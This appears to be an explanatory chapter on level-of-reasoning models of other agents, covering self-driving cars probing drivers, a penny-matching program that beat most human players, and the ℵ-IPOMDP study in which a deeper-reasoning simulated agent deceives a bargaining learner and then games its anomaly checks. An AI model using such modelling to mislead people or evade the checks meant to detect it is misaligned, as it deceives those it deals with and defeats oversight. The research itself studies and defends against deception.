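Under such a rule, uncertainty about the other driver's level can make the car wait. Suppose, as an invented example, that pulling out would violate the safe distance 0.5% of the time with a level-1 driver and 8% of the time with a level-2 driver. If the two levels are equally likely, the overall risk is 4.25%, and the car has to wait until the probability of level 2 drops to about 7%. A car that assumed level 1 from the start would go at once, but would take an 8% risk whenever the driver was level 2.

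In the simulated overtaking task, the car returned to its own lane quickly in front of a level-1 driver but stayed in the passing lane longer beside a level-2 driver. At a forced merge, it went ahead of the level-1 driver and behind the level-2 driver. The simulated drivers had known rewards and behaved as the car's models assumed, so these results show that the planning works but not that it would work with people.

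This car replans every second with an updated posterior, but it never acts in order to learn the other driver's level. When it plans its next three actions, the second and third can't depend on how the other driver reacts to the first, so revealing the driver's level adds nothing to an action's value in the plan.

### Acting to find out the level

A car can also choose an action because drivers at different levels will react to it differently. It might edge towards the lane line to see whether the other car brakes.

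The Go/Yield game shows when this is worth doing. In the version where level 0 treats the other car as stationary, a level-1 driver goes 13% of the time and a level-2 driver 96%. The learner gains 2 by going alone and loses 1 in a collision. If both levels are equally likely, going without further information earns about 0.36 on average. A learner that knew the level would go only in front of level-1 drivers and earn about 0.80.

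Now suppose the learner can nudge first. A level-1 driver brakes in response 90% of the time and a level-2 driver 30% of the time, and the nudge doesn't affect what they do afterwards. If the driver brakes, the probability of level 1 rises to 75% and the learner should go. If the driver doesn't brake, it falls to 12.5% and the learner should yield. The learner earns 0.59 on average this way, so the nudge is worth making if the time, discomfort and risk it adds lower the average reward by less than 0.23.

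If the learner is already 90% sure that the driver is level 1, the nudge is worth nothing. Even if the driver didn't brake, the probability of level 1 would only fall to 56%, and going would still be the better choice. A car rewarded simply for reducing its uncertainty would make pointless nudges in cases like this.

A planner can value a nudge by searching a tree of possible futures, where each branch contains an action by the car, a reaction by the driver and the resulting posterior. If drivers at different levels would react differently to an action, the car can learn from the reaction and choose better later, so the action scores well without a special bonus. *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* connects this to dual control, an engineering approach that treats a model's unknown parameters as hidden states and infers them while the system is running. *Planning for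 cars that coordinate with people* also has the car plan actions to gather information about drivers' internal states, and argues that cars which only try to stay out of people's way end up defensive and hard to read.

In *Anytime Game-Theoretic Planning with Active Reasoning About Humans' Latent States*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021) use a tree search of this kind in a planner that infers both a driver's reasoning level and how irrationally the driver chooses. The planner also keeps the probability of unsafe outcomes below a limit. They tested it on merges in simulations and user studies. Three of the four researchers also developed the driving algorithm for learning rewards. *Game Theoretic Decision Making by Actively Learning Human Intentions* (2023) applies a similar approach to lane changes, and its algorithm runs in real time in a realistic driving simulator.

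Besides taking a few seconds, probing with a nudge moves the car closer to someone who has not agreed to take part in a test, and the most informative nudges may be the riskiest. A safety limit rules those out and leaves the car with weaker evidence. The nudge may also change the driver's opinion of the car, so what the car then observes is partly a reaction to its own behaviour.

Predicting people with theory of mind also takes more computation. In *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning* (2021), a simulated car tries to merge into a gap that is too small, but the driver behind will make room if the car gradually turns towards the gap. Of the models tested, only the one with theory of mind predicted this. It had no advantage before or after the merge, so a car that switched to it only when needed earned nearly as much reward as one that always used it, with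 far less computation.

A car that also has to learn a driver's rewards needs to try more than one kind of nudge to tell whether the driver is level-1 or cautious, just as an outside observer needed to see several kinds of encounter.

### Matching pennies against people

The strongest evidence that tracking someone's level can help against real people comes from a much simpler game. In *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019), a program hid a treasure on the left or the right, and a person chose where to dig. The person won a coin for choosing the same side and lost one otherwise. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each side with equal probability, and neither can expect to win.

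In their model, a level-0 person expects the program to hide the treasure where it was last time. Each further level responds to the one below, and the choices repeat every four levels:

| Level | Where the person digs next |
|---|---|
| 0 | Where the program last hid the treasure |
| 1 | The side they did not choose last time |
| 2 | The side where the treasure was not |
| 3 | The side they chose last time |

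People can change level from one round to the next, with probabilities that depend on whether they have just won or lost. The program learns these probabilities for each person along with their current level. It assumes that people follow their level's choice 95% of the time, and it plays its own best response only 95% of the time to make its method harder to detect.

Thirty volunteers each played 150 rounds against this program and 150 against one that chose at random. The order was random, and the volunteers didn't know there were two programs. The level-based program beat 27 of the 30, and its winnings kept growing throughout the game. The random program's average winnings stayed near zero. When the researchers replaced the people with simulated players that fitted the model exactly, the level-based program won only slightly faster.

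Tian and colleagues take this as indirect evidence that the model captures something important about human decisions. It is good evidence that people's choices have patterns, but weaker evidence that those patterns come from levels of reasoning. After a win, the person and the program have just chosen the same side, so levels 0 and 3 stay on that side and levels 1 and 2 switch. After a loss, levels 0 and 1 switch and levels 2 and 3 stay. The program therefore learns how often each person stays or switches after winning and after losing, and a person can have such habits without thinking about the program.

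Machines built in the 1950s exploited habits like these without modelling levels of reasoning. One built by David Hagelbarger won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds, or 53%. A comparison with a modern program of that kind would show what the levels add. The random opponent can't show this, because every strategy breaks even against it on average.

The explanation doesn't matter to someone who only wants to win. But the result shows what can happen to a player whose opponent models them better than they model the opponent.

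### Deceiving a learner that reasons less deeply

A person who can teach a learner can also mislead it, because both involve predicting what the learner will infer from each action. To teach, the person chooses the action that leads the learner to the truth. If their interests conflict, the person may instead choose one that leads the learner to a mistake that benefits the person.

*ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) studies such deception in simulated games. It builds on interactive POMDPs, which extend POMDPs by giving an agent beliefs about other agents' beliefs as well as about the physical world (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2009, *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*). Alon and colleagues number the levels from −1, but the numbers here start from 0, as before.

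Their main example is a bargaining game repeated for 12 rounds. In each round, a sender has one unit of money and offers part of it to a receiver, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver rejects the offer, both get nothing.

A level-0 sender is one of three types. One makes random offers. The other two want to keep as much as possible and will not settle for less than a threshold of 0.1 or 0.5. They start with low offers and raise them after a rejection. A level-1 receiver uses Bayes' rule to infer the sender's type from the offers. It rejects low offers from a sender with a threshold to push the next ones up, but accepts any offer from a random sender because rejecting it achieves nothing.

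A level-2 sender can simulate all this. It opens with a fairly generous offer, which a sender with a threshold would almost never make, and the receiver concludes that the offers are random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting them because a random sender is as likely to make a low offer as a high one. On average, the sender kept 40% more than the receiver expected if its threshold was 0.1, and 70% more if it was 0.5. Throughout the game, the receiver thought the sender was most likely random.

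Alon and colleagues point out that this receiver is doing a simple form of IRL. It infers what the sender wants from the sender's actions, but mistakenly considers only senders who don't reason about it. More rounds don't help as long as the true explanation isn't one it considers. Alon and colleagues describe similar behaviour in their earlier work on buyers and sellers, where a buyer pretends to want one item so that the seller offers the item they do want at a lower price.

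A car that plans using a posterior over drivers' levels could be open to the same trick. With the Go/Yield probabilities used for the nudge, a single assertive move raises the probability the car assigns to a driver being level 2 from 50% to 88%, and the car then yields. A driver who understands this can make one assertive move at the start of every encounter and always go first. A reward learner observing the same encounters would infer that the driver cares little about safety, when the driver was counting on the car to stop.

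### Noticing what the model cannot explain

A learner can't ensure that it understands the other players by adding one more level of reasoning, because one of them may reason a level deeper. Alon and colleagues argue that an agent with a finite number of levels can never correctly model everyone who reasons more deeply than it does. But it can notice that none of its explanations fits another agent's behaviour, even if it can't tell what that agent is doing.

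They give the receiver two checks, which it applies to each type of sender after every round:

- **Is the sequence of offers typical?** The receiver simulates many sequences from the type in question and compares them with the real one. It does this by compressing each sequence with an ordinary file-compression program. A long run of identical low offers compresses much better than random offers would, which counts against a random sender.
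- **Is the total reward typical?** The receiver also simulates how much it should have earned by now, and rejects the type if its actual earnings fall outside the usual range.

Once a type fails either check, the receiver rules it out permanently. If no types are left, the receiver stops trying to predict the sender and rejects every further offer, even though the receiver then gets nothing too. In games where one player's gain is the other's loss, the receiver instead plays the strategy that limits its losses against the worst possible opponent.

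By a rough calculation, the second check can make the sender give much more. If a receiver accepts 12 random offers, it earns 6 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. A sender who offers 0.5 once and 0.1 eleven times gives only 1.6, about four standard deviations below that average. If the receiver tolerates only the middle 80% of totals, the sender has to give at least about 4.6 to pass the final check.

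In the simulations, the sender still pretended to be random but had to vary its offers and give more away, so the gap in earnings shrank. Much of this effect came from the threat of rejection, because a sender who can simulate the receiver knows in advance that it will carry out the threat. Under most settings, the sender with a threshold of 0.5 stopped trying to bargain, since the offers needed to avoid an alarm were no longer worth making.

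The check can also raise false alarms. In the calculation above, a random sender would fall outside the middle 80% one time in five at the final check alone, and the receiver checks after every round. Alon and colleagues ran 50 simulations at each of 25 settings and found that the receiver earned less from random senders under strict settings, because it punished them when they had done nothing wrong. They suggest that a similarly oversensitive check could also help explain suspicious or conspiratorial thinking in people.

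The checks still leave a deeper reasoner with an advantage, because one who knows how they work can take as much as possible without setting them off. An alarm also doesn't show that anyone is being deceptive. Alon and colleagues assume that the receiver's model can be wrong only because the players differ in depth, but a real learner might also have the wrong level-0 policy or not know a local convention. Their evidence comes entirely from simulated agents in two games.

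For a reward learner, detecting behaviour that its model can't explain is more useful than punishing it. A car can't stop everyone else from merging because one driver behaved strangely. It can leave that encounter out when it updates its reward weights, or treat the weights as less certain, instead of assigning the driver to the closest level of reasoning when none fits well. If it left out every encounter its model couldn't explain, though, it would learn only from people who already behave as the model predicts.
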